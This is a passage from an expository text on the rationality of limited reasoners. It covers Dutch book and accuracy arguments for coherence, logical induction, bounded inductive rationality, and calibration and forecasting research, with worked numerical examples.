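Hacking's rule also requires nothing of a person who never looks for connections among her beliefs. To criticise her, we need to explain why incoherence is bad for the person who has it.

### A loss whatever happens

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, writing between the world wars, gave the best-known reason for requiring coherence. They treated credences as prices. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays €1 if it rains, so she is willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.

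Suppose she also has a credence of 0.6 that it will *not* rain. A bookmaker can sell her both bets for €1.20. Exactly one pays, so she gets €1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, he would buy both bets from her for 80 cents and collect €1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book. An agent is exposed to one if and only if her credences are incoherent.

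A person can refuse to bet, but defenders of the argument reply that the bets only reveal a conflict that was already there. Owning both bets is the same as owning €1, yet she values the two together at €1.20.

A second argument relies on accuracy instead of bets. A credence's error is the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a total error of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. She could therefore have been more accurate without knowing anything about the weather.

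### When the losing bets are hard to find

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in a difficult theorem. A bookmaker who has a proof buys a bet from her for 50 cents that pays him €1 if the theorem is true. She is certain to lose 50 cents. To exploit her in de Finetti's sense, the bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that she does not. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the requirement implausibly strong.

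A bookmaker who has secretly seen a coin land heads can take money from a perfectly coherent agent, yet nobody would conclude that her credence of 0.5 was faulty. A defender of coherence can correctly reply that the coin might have landed tails, whereas the theorem could not have been false. But the woman cannot tell that the theorem couldn't have been false until she has a proof, and neither can a bookmaker who knows and can compute only as much as she can. Such a bookmaker could still exploit credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, because anyone can see that exactly one of the two bets will pay.

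Other cases fall between these. Someone might be 90 per cent sure of each of the three statements about the key: that Ann or Bob has it, that Ann doesn't, and that Bob doesn't. At most two of them can be true, so a person who buys a €1 bet on each for €0.90 pays €2.70 and gets back at most €2. Any two of the credences are coherent, so the bookmaker can find this loss only by looking at all three together.

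There is probably no fast general method for finding the bets that guarantee a loss. If an agent gives all its beliefs a credence of 1, a bookmaker has a sure win exactly when those beliefs are inconsistent. A bookmaker who could always tell quickly whether a sure win existed could therefore quickly check any set of beliefs for consistency, which is the intractable problem that Cherniak described. So the sure-loss argument gives a limited agent a good reason to remove incoherence that someone could find with a feasible amount of work, but a much weaker reason to remove all incoherence.

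### Degrees of incoherence

If an agent can't be fully coherent, how far it falls short may still matter. Around 2000, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proposed measuring incoherence by the largest sure loss that a bookmaker can impose, relative to the size of the bets. The loss has to be scaled this way because doubling the bets doubles the loss.

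There are several ways to measure the size of the bets, and they can give different results, so anyone who says that one person is more incoherent than another has to say which measure they are using. For example, the woman has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and a man might give each of ten horses a 12 per cent chance of winning a race that exactly one of them will win. Each pays €1.20 for a full set of €1 bets and gets €1 back, so each loses one sixth of the money they put at risk. But the promised payments total €2 for her two bets and €10 for his ten, so her loss is 10 per cent of that total and his is 2 per cent.

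In papers from 2017 and 2018, Staffel and the computer scientist Glauber De Bona used such measures to argue that an agent benefits from becoming more coherent, even if it never becomes fully coherent, provided that it does so in the right way. The table shows how several changes affect the woman's sure loss and the accuracy of her credences.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss on two €1 bets | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
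|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | €0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | €0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The nearest coherent credences to hers are 0.5 and 0.5. If she moves halfway there, she halves her sure loss and becomes slightly more accurate whether or not it rains. If she jumps to 0.9 and 0.1, she is fully coherent, but her error more than triples if it stays dry. Staffel and De Bona's guarantee, a partial answer to the problem of the second best, applies to an agent that moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences.

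The guaranteed improvement may not be the best one available, because it takes no account of the evidence. Suppose the woman's 0.6 for rain came from a good forecast and her 0.6 for no rain was a slip. She should then correct the slip and move to 0.6 and 0.4. If the forecast is right about the chances, her expected error is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48, which is lower than the 0.50 she would get by moving to 0.5 and 0.5. Finding the nearest coherent credences is also at least as hard as checking for coherence, since an agent that could always find them could see whether they differed from its own. Staffel and De Bona's argument shows that approximating coherence has some value, but in practice a person can follow the advice only within small groups of beliefs.

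### Does incoherence cost people anything?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) argue that coherence can't be a universal standard of rationality, partly because it is often unattainable and partly because useful strategies can violate it, as the rule for choosing among flats did when it led to circular preferences. They accept that coherence is valuable where it serves another goal, such as fairness. Their most distinctive contribution is to look for evidence that incoherence leads to the threatened losses.

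Arkes and his co-authors began with the money pump. A woman who prefers flat B to flat A, C to B, and A to C might pay €10 for each swap. After three swaps she would be back in flat A with €30 less, and the dealer could start again. They found 107 articles on money pumps, none of which showed that a real person had been repeatedly exploited this way.

They then looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. A well-known pair comes from a 1971 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic:

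- The safer gamble has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The riskier gamble has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people prefer to play the safer one and yet ask more money for the riskier one.

A trader could exploit a man who values the riskier of two gambles at $5 and the safer one at $3, but would rather have the safer one. The trader sells him the riskier gamble for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and buys that back for $3. The man then has no gamble and is $2 poorer.

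Of the 1,036 articles the search found, only four tested whether people lost money by reversing their preferences. In one experiment, a third of the choices were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. In another, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds. In a third, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In the fourth, the number of reversals started low and did not fall, but their average cost fell by 39 per cent.

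Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does. The second claim is better supported. The 1,032 articles that did not test for harm are no evidence that there was none. In the four studies that did test for it, people lost money until they made their behaviour more coherent, so a defender of coherence could cite the same results. People also learned because each mistake led to an immediate loss. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran a set of six auctions with real money but no trader to exploit the participants, and found that reversals did not become less common. Someone who buys the wrong insurance because her views are incoherent may never discover the mistake.

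A further argument compares two people's beliefs about AIDS. One is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause the disease and 1 per cent sure that it does. The other is 99.9 per cent sure that HIV causes it and 1 per cent sure that it does not. Only the first person is coherent, because the second person's credences add up to 100.9 per cent. Yet the South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a belief like the first person's, which delayed treatment and, by one estimate, led to some 330,000 deaths.

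The coherent person's squared error is 0.99² + 0.99², or about 1.96, close to the worst possible score of 2. The incoherent person's is about 0.0001. Moving to the nearest coherent credences would reduce his error by only about 0.00004, so his incoherence hardly matters when his beliefs are this close to the truth.

The example shows that coherence is not sufficient for good judgement, but few people have claimed that it is. Tversky and Kahneman, whose work Arkes and his co-authors criticise, wrote in 1974 that internal consistency is not enough for judged probabilities to be adequate. Defenders of coherence usually claim that it is necessary, and the example gives them no reason to withdraw that claim, since the second person would still be a little more accurate if he were coherent.

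Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, come closer to testing whether coherent people have better beliefs. They surveyed economists about PSA testing, which screens men's blood for signs of prostate cancer. Respondents whose probabilities were consistent with one another were no more accurate than the others. The men's beliefs about the test's advantages and drawbacks also did not explain whether they said they had taken it. Berg and colleagues suggest that consistency may be relatively unimportant in high-stakes decisions that reward accuracy.

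The finding about accuracy supports them, at least for this topic and this unusually numerate group. The finding about decisions is harder to use, because if the men's beliefs had no visible influence on whether they took the test, neither the inconsistency nor the accuracy of those beliefs could have affected that decision.

### Beliefs as prices in a market

This leaves limited agents without a positive standard for uncertain beliefs about logic and mathematics. Garrabrant and his co-authors built one by weakening the sure-loss argument. They require only that no bettor whose strategy takes a feasible amount of computation can exploit the agent's credences.

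They imagine a reasoner who writes down a new list of credences every day, and they separate what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even. Faced with a long row of ones, they have to stop and count. The theory has four parts:

- *Theorems.* A slow, mechanical process publishes proved statements. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to anticipate it.
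- *Shares.* Every statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
- *Prices.* The reasoner's credence in a statement is the price of its share. If her credence is 0.75, anyone may buy the share from her or sell it to her for 75 cents.
- *Traders.* A trader is a strategy that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. It may compute for longer each day, but the time must stay below some fixed power of the number of the day.

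Some of the statements may never be proved or refuted, so the theory needs a way to value a trader's shares before they are settled. It values them under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems published so far. If a trader has paid 40 cents for a share in an open conjecture, she is 60 cents up on assignments that make the conjecture true and 40 cents down on those that make it false. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the highest of these values grows without limit while the lowest never falls below some fixed floor. The floor excludes traders who can win ever larger sums only by risking ever larger losses. A reasoner that no such trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it a logical inductor.

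Suppose that every day a reasoner prices a new statement and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader who sells her one share of each receives $1.20 and will have to pay out exactly $1, whichever is true. The trader is $20 ahead after 100 days and $200 ahead after 1,000. Because this profit grows without limit and involves no risk, the reasoner is not a logical inductor. If she made the mistake on only 100 days, the trader's profit would stay at $20, and she could still be a logical inductor.

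If nobody can predict remote digits of pi efficiently, no trader with limited computing time can make a steady profit from a reasoner who prices a $1 bet on "the nth digit is a 7" at 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, on this assumption, a logical inductor's credence in such statements approaches 10 per cent as n grows. The reasoner can hold the credence that seemed sensible for Savage's bettor, although each statement is certainly true or certainly false. A bookmaker with a list of the digits could still ruin her, but his winnings would not violate the logical induction criterion, because he could not have computed the list in time.

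### What Garrabrant and colleagues proved

Their main theorem is that a computer program can satisfy the criterion, whatever process publishes the theorems. The program adds more and more traders to a single combined trader, and each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader would not trade. Such prices exist only if traders respond smoothly to prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would trade at every price. If its orders instead change gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, they must pass through zero at some price.

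*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches why each credence of a logical inductor converges. Suppose the price of some share kept falling below 40 cents and rising back above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy below 40 and sell above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Her profit would grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion forbids.

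A similar argument proves that the limiting credences are coherent. If the limiting prices broke a law of probability, some trader could profit from the discrepancy for ever. The limiting credence is also below 1 for any statement that is never proved, and above 0 for any statement that is never refuted.

Coherence in the limit would be a poor standard by itself. A reasoner could be certain both that a very slow program will output 0 and that it will output 1, correct herself when the program finished, and still be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors do better, because they learn to respect relationships of this kind before anyone can settle the individual claims. In a long series of pairs of mutually exclusive claims, a trader can exploit credences that add up to more than 1 for each pair without knowing which claim is true. The reasoner must therefore learn the pattern, if a feasible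 computation can generate the pairs.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 conditions that earlier writers had proposed for good reasoning about logic. They designed their criterion to satisfy two of them, that a program can carry out the method and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten others follow from it, including a form of calibration. These results support the criterion beyond the story about traders, much as deriving all the laws of probability from a single requirement strengthened the traditional argument.

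"Logical Induction" lists 17 conditions that a good method of assigning credences would ideally meet, but no method could meet them all. One condition says that someone who checks more and more instances of a generalisation should approach certainty that it holds in every case. No computable method can satisfy that and also be coherent in the limit. Some attractive demands on belief therefore conflict for any agent that has to compute its credences, even one with unlimited time.

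### How little the criterion asks of an agent today

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their program as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and the proofs show what happens eventually but give poor bounds on how long it takes. The program also doesn't select which statements to work on, so it may use computing power on statements irrelevant to any decision the agent faces.

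The most serious of these limits, for judging a person's beliefs, is that the criterion applies only in the long run. If we replaced a logical inductor's credences for the first million days with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a limited amount in a limited time. A human life lasts about 30,000 days, so nothing a person believes during her life can violate the criterion, even if she gives 60 per cent to rain and 60 per cent to no rain.

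The reasoner in the theory also gains computing power every day, whereas a person's brain stays about the same size. The idea of limiting the bookmaker still applies to people. It supports the conclusion that incoherence is a fault when someone with roughly the agent's own resources could detect it, and it shows that a precise theory can do without logical omniscience. Deciding how many such faults to tolerate at a given time requires Good's kind of calculation.

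### From beliefs to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the idea of testing rivals directly to decisions. The agent faces an endless series of choices. After each one it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and it never learns what reward the other options would have given. In one example, it can take a certain reward of 0.6 or an option whose reward is the 10^100th binary digit of pi. Perfect rationality requires the agent to compute the digit and act on it, which is probably impossible. Most people would say it should take the 0.6.

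In place of traders, the theory has hypotheses. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also states the reward it expects from its own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent boundedly rational if it satisfies two requirements:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total of rewards minus promises on those tests falls without limit.

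An agent could satisfy the first requirement alone by always expecting nothing. The second requires it to raise its estimates to match those of any hypothesis whose predictions prove accurate, and it then has to earn what it expects.

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure payment, which varies, and the value of a new, remote binary digit of pi, which it can't predict. The table shows the results of testing three hypotheses 100 times each.

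| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward | Rewards minus promises after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment | The sure payment | The sure payment | 0 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | 0.50 | about +1 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.70 | 0.50 | about −20 |

The promises of the first two hypotheses are met, so in the long run the agent must expect at least the sure payment, and at least 0.49. The same holds for any other promise below 0.5, so the agent must expect at least 0.5 or the sure payment, whichever is larger. It must also earn that much on average, which it can do only by betting on the digit when the sure payment is below 0.5 and taking the payment when it is above. It may reject the third hypothesis, whose record keeps getting worse.

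The tests need not cost much. If the sure payment is always 0.6, each test of a bet on the digit loses 0.1 on average. An agent that tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 11 tests in its first 1,024 rounds, so it loses about 0.001 per round on average. The agent never stops testing, but its average loss per round keeps shrinking.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a given reward, their agent learns to obtain at least that much on average. Since the agent can always decline a bet, it avoids sure losses in the long run. They also show that a program with limited computing power can satisfy both requirements.

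Their theory covers a case in which logical omniscience is impossible, however much computing power the agent has. A program must choose between a sure 0.5 and a box that holds 1 if the program's code leads it to choose the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the program always chooses the better option and already knows every result of its own computations, including this choice. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, the box holds 1, so it takes the box. If it knows that it will take the box, the box is empty, so it takes the 0.5. Either way its choice contradicts what it knows, so no such program can exist. An agent that meets the two requirements learns to take the 0.5 and to expect 0.5. The puzzle is artificial, but people who try to outguess one another face a milder version of it, because each is part of what the other is reasoning about.

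Like logical induction, the theory guarantees nothing about any single decision. Its agent learns to do well on the current choice, without considering how that choice affects later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues warn readers not to expect advice on how best to use ten hours of computing time on a given problem, or on what odds to accept when betting on an unproved conjecture. They think no theory could provide this in general. An agent that meets their requirements will eventually treat unpredictable binary digits as even bets, but at first it may give them any odds.

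Savage's bettor, who has one chance to guess one digit, therefore gets no guidance from either theory. If 10 per cent is the right credence for her, the reason must depend on what she knows now. She may know, for instance, that each of the ten digits makes up about a tenth of the digits of pi computed so far, and that nobody has found a pattern that would favour any digit further along.

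## Can a limited agent be calibrated?

Savage's bettor cannot tell from one digit whether 10 per cent was the right credence. Suppose she considers a thousand remote digits of pi and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. If a tenth of them are sevens, she is perfectly calibrated, though she has computed nothing. Similarly, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is calibrated without looking at the sky. Calibration requires much less than knowledge does, so a limited agent has a better chance of achieving it, but doing so may not be worth much.

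### The Brier score and its parts

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by their mean squared error, so lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

The bettor scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. She knows no more about her digits than he knows about the weather, but her questions are more one-sided. Anyone who always states the overall frequency f scores f × (1 − f), the base uncertainty of the questions. Other forecasters may do better or worse than that:

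Brier score = base uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Calculating the last two parts requires grouping the days by forecast and finding how often it rained in each group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and these frequencies. Resolution is the average squared gap between these frequencies and the overall frequency, so it is high when a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. The table compares three forecasters in the same town.

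| Forecasts | Base uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% on half the days and 10% on the rest, both correct | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 70% before every rainy day and 20% before every dry one | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Only the third forecaster is badly calibrated, yet her forecasts are by far the most useful. Anyone who tracks them will soon learn to take an umbrella when she says 70%. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

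### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a forecaster who learns each day's weather before she forecasts the next day's. If she gives rain a 30 per cent chance, she regards a bet at those odds as fair, so she expects the gap between outcome and forecast to be zero on average. The same is true the next day, whatever happened today, because she will have taken today's weather into account. In her view, the gaps therefore behave like winnings from a series of fair bets, and their average shrinks towards zero. Over 10,000 days, the standard deviation of that average is at most half a percentage point.

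The argument works for any set of days that a critic can pick out before seeing their weather, such as Mondays, days after rain, or days with a forecast near 30 per cent. Dawid proved that if the set keeps growing, a coherent forecaster must be certain that her average forecast for those days will match the frequency of rain on them in the long run.

Dawid thought this result was embarrassing for coherence. Suppose that for years it rains on only 20 per cent of the days when a coherent forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. She ought to learn from that, but she gave no credence to lasting miscalibration, so she has to attribute her record to chance. If she starts announcing 20 per cent whenever she judges the chance to be 30, she is incoherent, because she then has two probabilities for one event on the same information. Her 30 per cent was already supposed to take the bad record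 into account. Dawid doubted that any coherent set of beliefs could monitor its own calibration well enough to avoid the problem, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

Kadane defended coherence in a comment printed with Dawid's article. He pointed out that the forecaster in the theorem never forgets anything relevant and has decided in advance how she would respond to any news, including new meteorological theories. Kadane thought no human could do this. A limited agent avoids much of the dilemma because her forecasts cannot have taken everything into account. A bad record is therefore evidence that she has missed something, and she has good reason to correct for it.

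Dawid also recommended treating one's own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical program, but he knew of no guarantee that incoherent corrections would improve the forecasts. Foster and Hart later supplied one. Whenever the forecaster is about to say 30 per cent, she replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she was about to say 30. In the long run, this lowers her Brier score by her entire calibration error, whatever the weather. The third forecaster in the table would soon say close to 100 and 0, and her score would approach zero. The correction requires only a running average for each forecast value, but the forecaster has to use the same few values repeatedly and find out what happened each time.

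### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who randomises can even guarantee calibration while knowing nothing about her subject. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster does not randomise, Nature can win by sending rain whenever she puts the chance of rain below 50 per cent and dry weather otherwise. It then always rains when she says 40 per cent and never when she says 60.

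The forecaster wins if she can pick her forecast at random, so that Nature may know the odds but can't foresee the result. In one simple method, she forecasts in steps of 10 per cent and keeps a running error for each step, which is the number of rainy days minus the number the forecast implied. If she has said 40 per cent on ten days and it rained on seven of them, the error at 40 per cent is +3. If a forecast has an error of zero, she uses it. If none does, the error must be positive at 0 per cent and negative at 100 per cent, so some forecast with a positive error must be immediately below one with a negative error.

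Suppose the error is +3 at 40 per cent and −1 at 50 per cent. She then says 40 with probability 1/4 and 50 with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen her record at 40 and improve it at 50, and dry weather would do the opposite. With these odds the two effects nearly cancel in either case, so Nature gains almost nothing by its choice. With finer steps and enough days, she can bring her stated probabilities as close to the frequencies as she likes. But *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that the error beyond a fixed tolerance shrinks, in general, only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts.

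Such a forecaster can miss obvious patterns. Foster and Hart give the example of a place where rainy and dry days alternate. Someone who forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is almost perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.25, while anyone who spots the pattern can score 0.

The method is quick for yes-or-no questions, but questions with many possible answers are harder. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) studied a smoothed form of calibration that averages over days with nearly the same forecast. This test groups days on which the forecaster says 49.9 with days on which she says 50.1, so Nature's trick fails and she can pass without randomising. Hazan and Kakade proved that any method that stays fast as the number of possible answers and the required precision grow would also quickly find approximate Nash equilibria of two-player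 games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, and most computer scientists doubt that there is a fast general method for finding one.

In the proof, the forecaster predicts both players' moves, and each player responds to the forecast about the other. If the forecasts are calibrated, each player is responding to how the other plays, so they have found an equilibrium. The result concerns the worst case and does not apply to forecasts of rain.

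### Which patterns should a forecaster notice?

Suppose that in the town with 30 per cent rainy days, it rains on 65 per cent of the days after a rainy day and 15 per cent of the days after a dry one. A forecaster who always says 30 per cent is calibrated overall, but a critic who looks only at the days after rain will find the forecasts 35 points too low. Calibration on every set of days is too much to demand. One such set is the rainy days themselves, on which any forecast short of certainty is too low, and only someone who already knows the weather can pick out that set. A fair test for a limited agent should use only groups that a limited critic could identify.

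In 2018 the computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum made this idea precise and called it multicalibration. A designer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires the forecasts to be approximately calibrated within each. In their method, she finds a group in which some forecast is off by more than a set tolerance, corrects it, and repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of days it affects times the square of the gap. Raising the forecast from 30 to 65 per cent on days after rain, for example, lowers the score by 0.3 × 0.35², or about 0.037. If she corrects only gaps of at least 10 points that affect at least 5 per cent of days, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.0005. Since the score starts at 0.21 and can't fall below 0, she makes at most 420 corrections.

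Finding the groups that need correcting takes the most computation. With 30 yes-or-no facts about each day, a designer who defines groups by requiring, excluding or ignoring each fact has about 2 × 10^14 groups to check. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors proved that this search is as hard as the standard machine-learning problem of finding a rule in a given class that predicts noisy data slightly better than chance. That problem is easy for some classes of rules and apparently intractable for others.

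Cynthia Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Gal Yona proposed a related standard in 2021, called outcome indistinguishability. It compares the real weather record with a simulated one, in which a coin weighted according to each day's forecast decides whether it rained. The forecasts are good enough if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish the two records. When the tests can use only the facts about a day, its forecast and its weather, this is essentially multicalibration. More demanding versions allow tests to use the forecasting program's outputs on other cases, or its code. Dwork and her co-authors showed how to construct forecasting programs that meet every version, but also proved that the more demanding versions can require much more complex programs.

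Garrabrant and colleagues proved similar results about logical inductors, whose credences no trader with limited computing time can exploit indefinitely. Suppose a logical inductor keeps giving about 80 per cent to statements on a list that a feasible computation can generate, and each statement can eventually be proved or refuted. If the share of true statements among them converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. They note that a reasoner could cheat on this test by giving 80 per cent to statements it is sure of, to raise the share that are true. They therefore also proved that no feasible method of selecting statements reveals a lasting bias, if the share of true statements among those selected converges.

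The frequency of true statements may never settle when many statements depend on the same fact. In one example, statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is tied to its own remote digit of pi, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each statement 50 per cent. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the statements so far are true, and if the next block is false, that share drops to 10 per cent or less. Her record looks terrible even though her credences are sensible. The bias disappears on selections of statements sparse enough for her to learn one answer before she predicts the next. Like the rest of the theory, this is guaranteed only in the long run.

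Measuring calibration can be difficult too. One natural measure is the smallest change that would make a set of forecasts perfectly calibrated. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proved that computing this measure exactly is NP-hard in general, though a polynomial-time method can approximate it to within any fixed margin. A sample of forecasts also tends to look worse calibrated than the forecaster is. Reducing that distortion from 10 points to 1 may require about a thousand times as many forecasts.

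When there are many possible outcomes, even a test designed around practical decisions can take too long to compute. Decision calibration requires forecasts to be unbiased in the cases where they would lead someone to choose a particular act. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves, under a standard assumption, that no method can check this in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists finding an efficient and meaningful definition of calibration for many outcomes as an open problem.

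### Why people's ranges are too narrow

People are often poorly calibrated even when no adversary chooses the outcomes. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), participants gave ranges that should have contained the right answer 90 per cent of the time but did so only 30 to 35 per cent of the time. Different instructions on how to make the estimates hardly changed this.

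The psychologists Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson explained such results in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) with a naive sampling model. Someone who doesn't know the population of Burma recalls a few other Asian countries and treats them as typical of the rest. She wrongly assumes that a small sample has the same spread as the whole group.

Suppose she recalls n countries at random and gives the range from the smallest to the largest. Counting Burma, each of the n + 1 countries is equally likely to be the smallest and equally likely to be the largest. Burma therefore falls outside her range with probability 2/(n + 1) and inside it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). On average, a range based on three countries includes Burma 50 per cent of the time, and one based on four includes it 60 per cent of the time. She would need to recall 19 countries to reach 90 per cent.

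The model also predicts that she will be much less overconfident about ranges that other people propose than about her own. If someone asks how likely a given range is to contain Burma's population, she can recall four countries, notice that one of their populations lies inside it, and answer 25 per cent. The share of a small sample that falls in a given range is a rough estimate but hardly a biased one.

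Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, tested 40 students on the populations of 188 countries. Half produced ranges that they were 50, 75 or 100 per cent sure contained the true figure, and the other half judged how likely those same ranges were to be right. The students who produced ranges were significantly more overconfident. The judges also became more overconfident when they later produced their own ranges for the same countries, so the difference came from the task rather than the people.

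The model also predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges, but their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Hansson and his co-authors suggested that both groups had recalled many of the same countries. That is plausible, since some countries come to mind more easily than others, but the experiment didn't test it.

Four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) also support the idea that people rely on small samples. Participants sometimes guessed a value that they knew, when asked, to be among the least likely. This would make sense if they drew a few values from memory each time they guessed. A model of this kind, limited by short-term memory, predicted the answers better than one in which people had stored a summary of everything they had seen. The limit on working memory that made Smith overlook the danger of his match may therefore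 also make people overconfident.

The draws may not be independent. If they are, a range that covers a third of cases implies a sample of only two. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a later model, each draw tends to resemble the one before it, so a larger sample could produce an equally narrow range.

People's ranges are not always too narrow. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* reports an experiment in which participants gave ranges that should have contained the answer half the time. The ranges contained it 66 per cent of the time for numbers on bingo balls and 69 per cent for guesses of weight. The bingo result is not a serious problem for the naive sampling model, because people can work out the chances without recalling examples. The weight result suggests that the bias also depends on the question and on how the experimenter asks for the range.

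### What practice and training can do

According to a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler that Dawid cites, experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated. *Insightful or wishful* (2010) reports that lawyers predicting the outcomes of their own cases were overconfident, and that more experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Asking them to list reasons why they might fall short of their goals did not help. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a lawyer may wait years for a verdict on a case unlike her last one. This difference in feedback probably explains much of the gap in calibration, though lawyers also have a stake in the result.

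Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence about training. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the American intelligence services sponsored a series in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, most of them less than a year away. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them, for instance, to start from how often similar events had happened. In 2016 Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that less than an hour of training had improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19.

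The researchers also found that working in teams helped, and that the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, did better still when grouped together. Training and teamwork improved resolution as well as calibration, so people were not just learning to give the same probability every time. Random assignment makes the effect of training credible. The benefits of practice and feedback are harder to isolate, because keen forecasters practise more and the volunteers could generally see their scores.

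### A fair demand, and its limit

It is fair to expect a limited agent to be calibrated on questions that it meets often and whose answers it learns. It should also be calibrated within groups that someone with its resources could easily pick out, such as days after rain. It can do both by keeping a record and using it to correct its forecasts. It would be unreasonable to expect calibration on every group that any computer could find. A forecaster can pass a simple calibration test while knowing nothing about what it is forecasting, so anyone choosing between two calibrated forecasters should compare their Brier scores on the same questions.

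Rare events don't provide enough of a record to check an agent's calibration. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a dam will fail this year at 0.1 per cent, when the correct figure is 1 per cent. A failure would do €1 billion of damage, and a repair that prevents it costs €5 million. She calculates an expected damage of €1 million and leaves the dam alone, but the expected damage is really €10 million, so she should repair it. Yet her mistake adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to her expected Brier score for this forecast. If she has also made 999 other forecasts that were well calibrated, nobody will find the mistake in her average score.

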